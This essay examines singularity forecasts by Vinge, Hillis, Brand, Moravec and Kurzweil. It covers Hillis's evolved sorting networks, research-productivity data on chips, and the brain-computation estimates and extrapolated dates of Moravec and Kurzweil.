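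If the singularity failed to arrive, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed for further improvement. Steady doubling would eventually close any finite gap between computers and brains, so Vinge's case for failure requires the feedback between computers and chip design to weaken before that happens. People would then own very powerful machines that they could not improve further. Signal processing might be superb, but no machine would ever wake up, and progress would end in something like Stent's golden age.

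In his 2005 conference talk, Vinge offered a half-joking rule for this failure, in which "Murphy's Law trumps Moore's Law". Under the rule, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system would rise only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential growth in hardware would yield only linear gains. He cited no measurements for the rule but named symptoms to look for: large software projects that failed, demand for hardware that fell behind Moore's law, and software too poor to support radical hardware research. He had already set a novel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in such a future, where programmers dig through software thousands of years old.

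Vinge later put the forecast more cautiously. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he called the singularity "a little extreme" but still the most likely non-disastrous future.

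## How did Daniel Hillis argue that computers speed up their own improvement?

Daniel Hillis, an American computer scientist, argued that computers were already speeding up their own improvement, although people still did part of the work. He made this case in *Back to the future (of 1994)* (Hillis, 1994), a February 1994 TED talk, and in *Close To The Singularity* (Hillis, 1996), the online text of his chapter in John Brockman's book *The Third Culture* (1995). Vinge had written that the singularity would not arrive if engineers could not automate the design of increasingly complex hardware, and Hillis worked on that kind of design. His company, Thinking Machines, built some of the fastest computers of the time and held the 1992 workshop whose estimates of the brain's power Vinge reported.

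### The Connection Machine

Hillis conceived his computer as a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ordinary computers worked through a task one step at a time, so the more facts a machine held, the longer it took to find the relevant one. People do not slow down as they learn more, even though the parts of a brain are far slower than transistors. Hillis concluded that the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a great many of them at once.

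Hillis's design, which he named the Connection Machine, had 65,536 very simple processors, all carrying out the same instruction at once on different data. Most parallel computers then had two to eight processors, according to Standage (2001) in *Rethinking Machines*, a profile of Hillis in The Economist. The wiring between processors was the hardest part. Hillis arranged it as a 12-dimensional hypercube, a network of 4,096 junctions, each connected to twelve others. Sixteen processors shared each junction, and a message could travel between any two junctions in at most twelve steps.

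The project needed hundreds of people and tens of millions of dollars, which was too much for a university. In 1983 Hillis founded Thinking Machines with Marvin Minsky, his mentor, and Sheryl Handler, who ran the business. The company's brochure promised a truly intelligent machine "that will be proud of us", as Taubes reported in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995). The first model, the CM-1, appeared in 1985.

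### A curve that could not last

Hillis began his TED talk with a routine slide comparing microprocessors with computer networks. Like most charts in his field, it showed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale. He said transport would look flat on such a chart. If transport had improved as fast as microprocessors, he said, he could get into a taxi the day after tomorrow and reach Tokyo in thirty seconds.

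At one doubling every two years, it would take about twenty years to make a thirty-second taxi ride across the Pacific possible. The flight lasts roughly ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, so cutting it to thirty seconds requires a 1,200-fold improvement, which is a little over ten doublings. Airliners were hardly any faster in 1994 than in 1974, so computers did improve much faster than air travel. But the comparison only shows fast growth beside slow growth. The straight line on Hillis's slide meant that the doubling time was constant rather than shrinking.

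Hillis did not believe such a curve could go on forever. He sketched possible endings on paper, including an S-curve that would hold until something totally different came along. He called himself an optimist and said people were probably in the middle of a transition "from the way the world used to be" to some new state. He turned to the history of life to work out what that state might be.

### Life as a series of faster recorders

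In Hillis's simplified account, life began about two and a half billion years ago with drops of oil that absorbed chemicals, grew and split. Each drop held a random mixture, so its offspring resembled it only loosely. The great advance was DNA, which recorded the cell's recipe in a form that could pass to the next generation. He described every later step as adding another way to record or exchange information.

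| Step | What it added | Time it took, according to Hillis |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with DNA | A recipe that cells could copy | About a billion years |
| Many-celled organisms | Exchange of DNA between cells, then one recipe for the whole community | About another billion years |
| Nerves and brains | Learning within a single lifetime | A few hundred million years |
| Language | Transfer of ideas from one individual to another | Less than a million years |
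| Electronics | Storage and exchange of information across whole societies | A few decades |

Hillis used the example of a fruit that makes animals sick to explain how brains speed up learning. A species without a nervous system can learn to avoid the fruit only if the individuals that eat it die off, over hundreds of thousands of years. An animal with a brain can learn this after one bad meal. Hillis left listeners to infer that language then lets the animal warn others.

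Hillis called the process autocatalytic, a word chemists use for a reaction whose products speed it up. "The more it changes, the faster it changes," he told the audience.

The history of life fits this description only loosely. Brains added a second, much faster way of learning alongside natural selection, but they did not make genes mutate faster. The table shows a succession of different processes, which took less and less time after the first two, and five such steps do not explain why there should be a sixth. Hillis also varied the durations. In the talk, he gave a billion years for each of the first two steps, but in the chapter he gave a billion for the first and a hundred million for the second. The numbers are illustrations, and a biologist who chose different major steps would get different intervals.

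### Two loops inside the computer industry

Hillis had better evidence from his own job, where each round of work produced tools for the next. He could not have designed his computers without recent advances in computers. The Connection Machine had billions of transistors, and he did not know what each of them did. He and his colleagues described what they wanted at a more abstract level and gave the description to a computer, which worked out the details much faster than they could have, sometimes by methods they did not quite understand.

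The second loop was simulated evolution, in which a computer generates programs at random, tests them, and breeds new ones from the best. Hillis said his company was using the resulting programs to make much faster computers, which would run the evolution faster. Neither the talk nor the chapter names a computer that an evolved program had improved.

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts only when a machine becomes a better designer than any person, whereas Hillis's loops start as soon as a computer is of any help to its designers. His claim is therefore easier to establish but also much weaker, since the slowest participant can still limit the pace. Hillis later acknowledged this. In *Danny Hillis interview* (Thiel, 2016), he said that progress would become extremely interesting once machines could improve their own intelligence, because it would be "no longer governed by the speed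 of human understanding". He thought that human understanding still more or less governed the pace in 2016.

Hillis compared people in the 1990s to single-celled creatures at the time when many-celled organisms were forming. "We're the amoebas," he said, and he thought people could not work out what they were creating. In the chapter he wrote that humanity was "close to the singularity" and that something fundamentally new would happen within his readers' lifetimes. He thought people might create intelligent machines, or telecommunications might merge them into a global organism. These possibilities resemble two of Vinge's four routes, but Vinge defined the singularity by superhuman intelligence, while Hillis defined it as the point at which extrapolating present trends leads to something incomprehensible, whatever the cause. He found the prospect frightening and exciting and did not say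 whether it would turn out well.

Hillis's argument in the talk and the chapter does not depend on anything becoming infinite. He was less careful in *The Millennium Clock* (Hillis, 1995), an essay for Wired, where he wrote that graphs of population, carbon dioxide, internet addresses and megabytes per dollar all "soar up to form an asymptote" just after the turn of the century. He called this the singularity. Such an asymptote implies hyperbolic growth rather than steady exponential growth. The version in the talk, where he said outright that the curves must bend, is more defensible.

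### Breeding programs that sort

When Hillis started his company, he believed that engineers could build each piece of intelligence separately. By the mid-1990s he still thought this possible in principle, but he estimated that it would take three hundred years. To manage a complicated project, engineers divide it into boxes, give each box to a team, and agree in advance on how the boxes will connect. A thinking machine might have boxes for vision, grammar and reasoning, and the vision box would need its own box for depth perception, and so on until tens of thousands of people were working on the machine. Hillis doubted that the brain divides up so neatly. Evolution had produced brains without any such plan, so he hoped to repeat the process inside a computer.

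His main published test of the method was on a much smaller problem. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), he tried to evolve sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. Each step compares the numbers in two particular positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Sorting three numbers takes three comparisons: first with second, second with third, then first with second again. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible, which matters for switching circuits and for the networks that connect processors.

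Hillis chose the problem of sorting lists of sixteen numbers, on which human designers had repeatedly beaten each other's records. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a sorting network that used 65 comparisons and conjectured that nobody could do better. By the end of 1969 the record was 60.

| Network for sixteen numbers | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
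| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
| Hillis, evolution with ordinary tests | 65 |
| Hillis, evolution with "parasites" | 61 |

Hillis ran the experiment on a Connection Machine with a population of 65,536 networks. The computer gave each network a sample of lists and scored it by the share it sorted correctly. It discarded the worse half, then produced a new generation by combining parts of the survivors and adding occasional random changes. Networks mated only with near neighbours on a grid, so different designs could develop in different regions. After as many as 5,000 generations, the best network needed 65 comparisons, the same number as the human design of 1962.

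Hillis found two reasons for the disappointing result. Once most of the population had settled on a fairly good design, almost any change made it worse, so improvement stopped. The tests had also become too easy to separate good designs from better ones, because nearly every surviving network could pass them.

Hillis therefore let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a set of ten to twenty lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. If a flawed design became common, the parasites that exposed its flaw spread too, which pushed the population toward other designs. Evolution with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, but Hillis saw no sign of this with parasites even after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computing because a few hard tests replaced many easy ones. The best network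 had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

This was an impressive result for a procedure with no understanding of sorting, but it was more modest than the one Hillis described to the TED audience four years later. There he said he had started with a hundred million random sequences of instructions and ended with programs that were "absolutely perfect" at sorting and much more efficient than any he could have written by hand. He may well have been right about his own abilities, but in the published experiment the best human designer was still ahead. Hillis also didn't start that experiment from nothing. He gave every member of the first generation the 32 comparisons that open most of the best known networks, equal to more than half the length of the network that eventually won.

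Hillis also gave different speeds in 1990 and 1994. In 1994 he told the audience that each generation took a few milliseconds, so he could reproduce millions of years of evolution in minutes. At five milliseconds per generation, five minutes allows 60,000 generations, or about 1.5 million years if a generation lasts 25 years, roughly the human figure. In 1990 he had reported between 100 and 1,000 generations a minute. Even the higher rate gives only 5,000 generations in five minutes, or 125,000 years. He may have had a faster machine or a simpler problem in mind by 1994, but he did not report the experiment in enough detail to check.

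Sorting also suits this method unusually well because a sorting network, unlike most products, can be tested completely. A network that correctly sorts every possible list of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that it works. Hillis said that he could not explain how his evolved programs worked but trusted them because they came from a long line of programs that had done the job. He answered worries about an evolved program flying an aeroplane by pointing out that passengers already trust human pilots, whose brains evolved and work in ways nobody understands. But pilots also have years of training and a record in the air, and an evolved program would need something comparable. In the 1990 paper, Hillis wrote that the kinds of problem for which simulated evolution gives good results were "not well understood".

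Hillis believed that much of human intelligence comes from culture, and that a thinking machine, unlike a sorting program, would have to interact with people and become part of their society. If so, much of its education would take place at the speed of human conversation, however quickly its programs could evolve.

The experiment supports part of Hillis's case, because it shows that a computer can find designs its owner did not think of, without being told how. Faster hardware made the experiment possible, but the largest improvement, from 65 comparisons to 61, came when Hillis changed the method by borrowing an idea from the biology of parasites.

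### Did better design tools make chips improve faster?

If computers were speeding up their own improvement, the effect should have been strongest in chip-making, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. The doubling time of Moore's law should have shortened, or chip makers should have needed less effort to maintain the same pace.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper of the same title sets out the calculation. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. They compared this number with the growth rate of transistors per chip.

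Between 1971 and 2014 the number of researchers rose 18-fold, while the transistor count kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher's contribution therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving roughly once a decade. If researchers had remained as productive as in 1971, the 2014 workforce would have doubled chip density about every forty days.

Productivity across the whole industry fell by a factor of eight on the narrowest definition of spending and by a factor of 26 on the broadest. For Intel the factor is 347, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so this mostly reflects the growth of one small firm. Larger research efforts may also contain more duplicated work. To correct for this, Bloom and colleagues considered halving the growth rate of research effort, an extreme adjustment that would still leave a fourfold decline in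 productivity.

Research productivity fell somewhat faster for chips, at 6.8 per cent a year, than for crop seeds, at about 5 per cent. Hillis's account might suggest the opposite, since crop research has less of the feedback he described. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may have fallen faster for chips because chip research expanded rapidly, and a larger workforce uses up the easier ideas sooner.

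Chip designers still needed computers. Nobody could arrange billions of transistors by hand, and without design software the doubling might have stopped altogether. The figures show only the net effect of better tools and harder problems, and for more than forty years the better tools did not fully make up for the harder problems. Chip makers kept to the two-year doubling by spending more. Hillis's "the more it changes, the faster it changes" is true of chips in the weak sense that each doubling adds more transistors than the one before, but the history of Moore's law does not support the stronger claim that feedback was shortening the time between doublings.

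### The end of Thinking Machines

In August 1994, six months after Hillis gave his talk, Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection, and he soon left. The company had led the market for parallel supercomputers in 1990, with sales of about $65 million, but much of its sales depended on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US Defense Department. DARPA had paid for all or part of about 24 Connection Machines. These subsidies came to $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue up to that time, and they ended after the Wall Street Journal revealed them in 1991. The next year the company lost $17 million.

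Many people blamed the company's failure on cuts in science funding after the Cold War, but Taubes blamed the management. Hillis and Handler had designed the CM-1 for researchers in artificial intelligence, few of whom could afford it, and it could not run programs in FORTRAN, the standard language of scientific computing. The company sold seven of the machines. Meanwhile, competitors were building supercomputers from smaller numbers of the cheap, powerful microprocessors already used in personal computers and workstations, and these could run existing software. Hillis adopted the same approach after eighteen months of argument inside the company. He later told Thiel that he had been "a bad business person".

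Thinking Machines' bankruptcy bears on where the improvement in computers came from, though it does not refute Hillis's theory of technological change. In the talk, Hillis described specialists using the most advanced machines to design still more advanced ones. But the chips that overtook his own improved so quickly because a large market of ordinary buyers paid for their development. Standage thought Thinking Machines had also helped put itself out of business by proving that massively parallel computers were feasible, which encouraged others to build them.

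By 2016 Hillis was describing graphics processors as "basically little Connection Machines". He said that large groups of them ran neural networks thousands of times faster than his biggest computers had, and could recognise faces and tell cats from dogs. His company had attempted such tasks with crude results. He had been right that these tasks needed many processors working in parallel, but programmers eventually succeeded by training networks on large collections of data rather than by breeding random programs.

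### The shrinking future and the slow clock

As a child, Hillis heard people talk about what would happen by the year 2000, and in the 1990s they were still talking about it. He said the future had been "shrinking by one year per year" all his life. He thought people sensed the approaching transition and saw no point in planning thirty or fifty years ahead for a world that would be completely different.

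Like Vinge's report that science-fiction writers had run into a wall, this is evidence only of what people expected. Banks, however, continued to grant thirty-year mortgages. Hillis also recognised a simpler explanation in *The Millennium Clock*, where he wrote that the three zeros in the year 2000 formed a convenient barrier, although he felt there was more to it than the date.

In a 1993 proposal quoted by the Long Now Foundation, Hillis suggested building a mechanical clock as a remedy. It would be as imposing as Stonehenge, tick once a year, sound once a century and send out a cuckoo every thousand years. He wanted it to run for ten thousand years, about as long as the history of human technology up to then. He and the writer Stewart Brand helped found the foundation, which began work in 1996 to encourage responsibility over such periods.

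Hillis could not explain how his evolved programs sorted numbers, but he wanted anyone who looked at the clock to be able to see how it worked, and a society with Bronze Age technology to be able to maintain it. The clock counts time with a mechanical binary calculator made of levers, because gears would wear out. An eight-foot prototype, completed in 1999, went to the Science Museum in London. Engineers were still assembling the full-sized clock inside a Texas mountain range in June 2026, according to InternetUA's *Годинник на 10 000 років* (2026).

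Brand restated the theory of autocatalytic technology for a general audience in *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?* (Brand, 2000), an essay in Time. He wrote that the telephone, the car and the jet aircraft had improved rapidly for a while, then settled into a stable form that people could get used to. Computers, biotechnology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were different because they supplied the tools for developing themselves and one another. Chip makers used new chips to design better chips, and biologists used computers to map human DNA. Brand feared that a civilisation driven by such technologies might become unstable, and that a society unable to plan ahead would be brittle.

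Brand did not think this made continued acceleration inevitable. The market for new devices might dry up if an ageing population tired of learning to use them, and religious or political movements might resist. He accepted that a country could not easily stop a technology by itself, because another would take it up. But he maintained that the new technologies "may be self-accelerating, but they are not self-determining", because their progress depended on an agreement with society that people were always renegotiating.

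Hillis described the loop between computers and their designers but said little about who paid for it. The history of his own company, which lost its government subsidies and then its customers, fits Brand's version better. The rising research budgets behind Moore's law also fit it better, since chip makers could sustain them only while people wanted to buy more powerful chips. Brand expected some technologies to advance quickly and others to stall. He thought the overall pace would be much slower than optimists hoped but much faster than pessimists thought people could stand.

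## How did Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil turn the argument into curves and dates?

Hillis described computers helping to improve computers, but he gave no dates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition, both gave dates, using the same method. First they estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match the human brain. Then they plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought in the past and extended the curve until it reached that estimate. This method predicts only when a computer at a given price would match the brain's computing power, but both men also gave dates for an intelligent machine.

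### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was programming a computer to judge depth from pairs of images, but it was far too slow to do this in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls trying to measure the shortfall instead. He counted the brain's switching operations and estimated roughly a trillion per second, a million times the speed of the computers his field was using. In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he concluded that engineers could close the gap in ten years with a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, linking a million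 microprocessors for a few billion dollars. Nobody started such a project, and by the end of the decade his estimate was twenty years.

For his book *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that do a similar job. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and biologists understand it better than most of the nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the sum in its later form:

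1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each of which reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so it needs 100 million for the whole image.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions per second.

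In 1988 Moravec had also put the retina at a billion operations per second, but he had multiplied by only 10,000 to get ten trillion for the whole brain. In *The Universal Robot* he called this "ten thousand Crays worth", after the leading supercomputer of the time. He later said he had scaled up by the number of neurons. His 1998 figures of 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain give a ratio of only a thousand, so the 1988 estimate must have assumed more neurons or included some further allowance.

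Moravec switched from counting neurons to comparing volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He argued that evolution could as easily produce two small neurons as one twice the size, so it should make the most of each unit of volume. He admitted that the retina was not typical, since it has to be thin enough for light to pass through. His figure for the brain could be too high if the retina's importance had made it unusually efficient, or too low if the need for thinness had held it back.

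Other people's estimates varied more widely. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, also started from the retina in *Brain limits* and estimated one trillion to 100 trillion operations per second. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), a published exchange between Moravec and his readers, includes a much higher figure from Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience. He treated the cortex as 100 million columns of cells with 100 trillion links between them, each carrying about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10,000 trillion instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec replied that the useful result of all this switching mattered, "not the fuss in doing it".

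Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary program uses about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue did the work of a computer running at about three trillion instructions per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could effectively apply a thirtieth of his brain's computing power to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a thousandth would have been just as plausible, so the match does not really test the estimate.

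### How far the date can move

In *Mind Children* Moravec wrote that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. The two dates are consistent if computing per dollar doubles every two years. The supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much, and closing that gap takes a little over thirteen doublings, or about twenty-seven years, so a personal computer of 2030 would match a supercomputer of about 2003.

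By 1998 Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain had risen tenfold. At the old rate of progress, this would have delayed parity by nearly seven years, but he still expected a personal computer to reach it in about 2030 because new data showed the price of computing falling faster. He calculated that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years from the Second World War until about 1980, every eighteen months in the 1980s, and every twelve months in the late 1990s.

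According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, personal computers in 1999 were a million times too weak to do the job of a human brain. Closing that gap would take about twenty doublings of computer power, since twenty doublings make a factor of 1,048,576. At one doubling a year, computers would match the brain in 2019, and at one every eighteen months, in 2029. Moravec allowed two or three decades. The table repeats the calculation with other doubling times, and with a brain that needs a thousand times more or less computer power than he estimated.

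| Power the brain requires | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandth of Moravec's estimate | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 |
| Moravec's estimate | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| A thousand times his estimate | 2029 | 2044 | 2059 |

A thousandfold error in the brain estimate adds or removes ten doublings, which moves the predicted date by ten to twenty years. Kurzweil found this reassuring, since even an estimate that was wrong by orders of magnitude would shift his predictions by relatively few years. He was right as long as exponential growth continued, but if it levelled off, a thousandfold shortfall might never close. An error of half a year in the doubling time moves the dates in the middle row of the table by ten years. Even if growth continues, the earliest and latest dates in the table are fifty years apart.

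Moravec's date was also partly a forecast of what people would pay for. He thought the biggest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he expected their owners to use them for physics, because nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human being when millions of people were available for less. He therefore based his date on a $1,000 machine, which, if computing power per dollar doubled every year, would arrive about fourteen years after the $20 million one. David Villa, one of his readers, objected that for a little more money such a machine might exceed human intelligence and begin to improve itself. Moravec replied that the project would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that few people saw enough need for it.

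Experts disagreed about the brain's power by much more than a factor of a thousand. At the August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, where Moravec spent part of that year on sabbatical, participants generally agreed that a mind could exist in something other than a biological brain. But Vinge reported that their estimates of how far existing hardware fell short ranged from three to ten orders of magnitude.

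The minority who suspected that single neurons are powerful computers cited two works, one of them a study of the cytoskeleton, the protein scaffolding that gives a cell its shape. When a reader raised the same possibility in 1998, Moravec answered that his estimate was based on what a whole retina does, so it already included whatever the scaffolding contributed there. This is a good answer if cells elsewhere in the brain work in much the same way. Wlodzislaw Duch, who ran a computational intelligence laboratory in Poland, added that all complex cells, even those of single-celled animals, contain such scaffolding, so it was unlikely to explain thought.

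### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed a general law to explain why the curve Moravec had extended should continue. He presented this law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and set it out step by step in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Under this law, any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for the next. Kurzweil counted technology as an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), he used Hillis's example of computers that work out many details of their own successors. He also added a second feedback loop, in which success attracts money. As computing becomes cheaper, people invest more in improving it, which raises the growth rate itself.

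Kurzweil accepted that no single method improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, but he argued that engineers turn to another when it nears its limit, and that the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth. He counted five methods of computing so far: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth, and he expected it to end by 2019, when chip features would be a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits would then take over.

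Moravec's history of the chip industry gives this some support. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that progress was nearly over because the finest details on a chip were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to print them. Manufacturers switched to shorter wavelengths and better materials, and progress sped up. Many of the solutions had been waiting in research laboratories for years. This history and Kurzweil's four changes of method are good evidence that computing did not depend on any one technique. They do not show that a successor will always be ready in time, and the whole succession could be part of a longer S-curve. Kurzweil also quoted a more modest explanation from Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought the trend was just "a set of industry expectations and goals".

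To show that the growth rate was rising, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation. The chart runs from the machines used in the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his own day. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the line curved upward. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2000. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he remarked that it had taken ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that the industry now added as much every day. Steady doubling would eventually produce a similar contrast, so his case for a rising rate depends on the shrinking doubling times.

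Kurzweil also offered a mathematical model. In its simple version, computing power per dollar is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the fuller version, total spending on computing also grows exponentially and speeds up the gain in knowledge. The growth rate then rises exponentially too, and Kurzweil called the result a "double exponential". (His printed solution contains a slip, since its exponent grows only with the square of time, but his equations do give a double exponential.)

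Kurzweil's model assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much engineers already know. Bloom and colleagues found instead that each doubling of chip density took more and more researchers. Kurzweil's second loop allows for growing budgets, but his equations omit the growing difficulty.

For the twentieth century he fitted this curve:

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

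The doubling time on the curve falls from about four years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and eight months in 2050. It never reaches zero, so the curve stays finite at every date, unlike hyperbolic growth and a separate model of Moravec's, which become infinite at a finite date.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and he called it "conservatively high". He also assumed that specialised circuits would perform brain-like calculations at a hundredth of the usual cost, which brought his dates forward by about six years. The table lists the dates he drew from the curve in 2001 alongside those that would follow if the doubling time had stayed at 1.2 years after 2000.

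| Computing power | Kurzweil's date | With a constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2028 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2048 |
| All human brains for $1,000 | 2049 | 2068 |
| All human brains for one cent | 2059 | 2088 |

The rising growth rate makes little difference to the first date but brings the last one forward by almost thirty years. The early forecast therefore depended only on the trend of the 1990s continuing, while the later ones depended on growth faster than anyone had yet seen. Kurzweil was not entirely consistent about the first date, because elsewhere in the essay he expected personal computers to match the brain by around 2020.

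He also applied the law to technology as a whole. MIT Libraries (2011) quotes his claim that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. He assumed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and the figure follows if the rate reached at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade. The first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is less than 15,000. He could measure the progress of computers in calculations per dollar, but he had no comparable unit for a year of general progress and relied on the spacing of historical milestones.

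### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil expected an artificial intelligence to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), because scientists would by then have worked out how the brain operates and could apply the knowledge to very powerful computers. This is one of his two best-known dates, neither of which is for when computer hardware would match the brain's power. In the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, he said that $1,000 of computing would have a thousand times the power of the brain by 2029. He also bet that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince human judges that it is a person.

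Kurzweil dated the singularity to 2045. In a Q&A accompanying his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described machines that redesign themselves faster and faster until unenhanced people can no longer follow technical progress. He said the non-biological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. That figure is possible on his assumptions, because if $1,000 of computing matches all human brains combined, a trillion dollars buys a billion times as much.

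AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds it unclear why a particular event should happen in 2045, when Kurzweil expected that year's new machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. The factor of a billion might set an upper limit on how long a great disruption could take, but the machines he expected in the early 2030s should already be disruptive. Vinge defined the singularity by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Kurzweil believed that a computer that reached human level would "necessarily soar past it". Kurzweil's forecast therefore puts the singularity, on Vinge's definition, soon after 2029.

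### Hardware is not software

The main objection to the two-step method is that a computer as fast as the brain still needs a program that makes it think. Moravec and Kurzweil both accepted this. In *The Singularity*, a talk for Edge, Kurzweil said that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, also looked first at processing power and then, separately, at ways of creating the software. He argued that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century.

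Moravec argued that software improves when researchers get faster machines. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but artificial intelligence programs still ran at about a million instructions per second throughout, because funding was short and each researcher got a smaller, cheaper machine. From 1990 the power available to these programs doubled every year. Robots could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s they were driving across the country. Moravec also explained how speed could make up for a lack of human insight. On slow machines, programmers had to write rules for recognising the parts of each printed letter. Once computers were about ten times faster, programs could learn the shapes from examples.

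Hanson, an economist, questioned whether Moravec's examples of chess, vision, speech and handwriting were representative. Many researchers had avoided these subjects because they seemed to need so much computing, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was the knowledge in the program. There was no particular reason to expect faster hardware to supply that knowledge. Duch made a similar complaint in the same commentary, writing that a large "fifth generation" project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and "not much came out of it".

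Hanson also asked why, if computing power set the pace, a funding agency should not dismiss most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec worked out an example in which a thousand researchers use ordinary computers, whose price halves every year, and have enough power for human-level intelligence in year 20. If the agency dismisses half of them and doubles the power for the others, the date is year 19. If it keeps only ten, each with a supercomputer, the date is year 14, but Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error to finish by then. This concedes a good deal, because the date then depends on how many experiments the problem needs as well as on the price of computers. Hanson pointed out that the example gave no figure for the number of experiments.

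Moravec argued that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 trials, counting every animal that lived or died, and by small steps that were each useful at the time. He thought engineers could follow the same path faster, and that a commercial robot industry would pay for it, since every improvement in a robot's abilities would help to sell it. The history of life shows that such a path exists for animals, but the idea that engineers could complete it in a few decades was a guess, because the robot industry had hardly begun.

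Kurzweil proposed to copy the software from the brain. Researchers would first slice a frozen brain into very thin layers and record every connection. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan a living brain from inside its capillaries. He did not think engineers would have to reproduce every detail. He estimated that the part of the human genome that describes the brain's initial design amounts to about 100 million bytes once the repetition is removed, roughly the size of Microsoft Word. As evidence that a scan could become a working program, he cited Lloyd Watts's model of part of the auditory system, which could locate and identify sounds in real time.

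The genome argument shows that a brain can grow from a fairly short description. But a short description may still be very hard to find or understand, and this one works only inside a living cell, whose chemistry does much of the construction. Kurzweil himself said that experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex. Hearing is also an easier case than most, because a researcher can play a sound and compare the model's response with the animal's. Nobody could say as exactly what the regions behind planning or humour compute. Kurzweil's fallback was to train large neural networks and let them read. He expected computers to be reading and understanding documents on their own by the second decade of the century, and then to work through all the world's books and journals.

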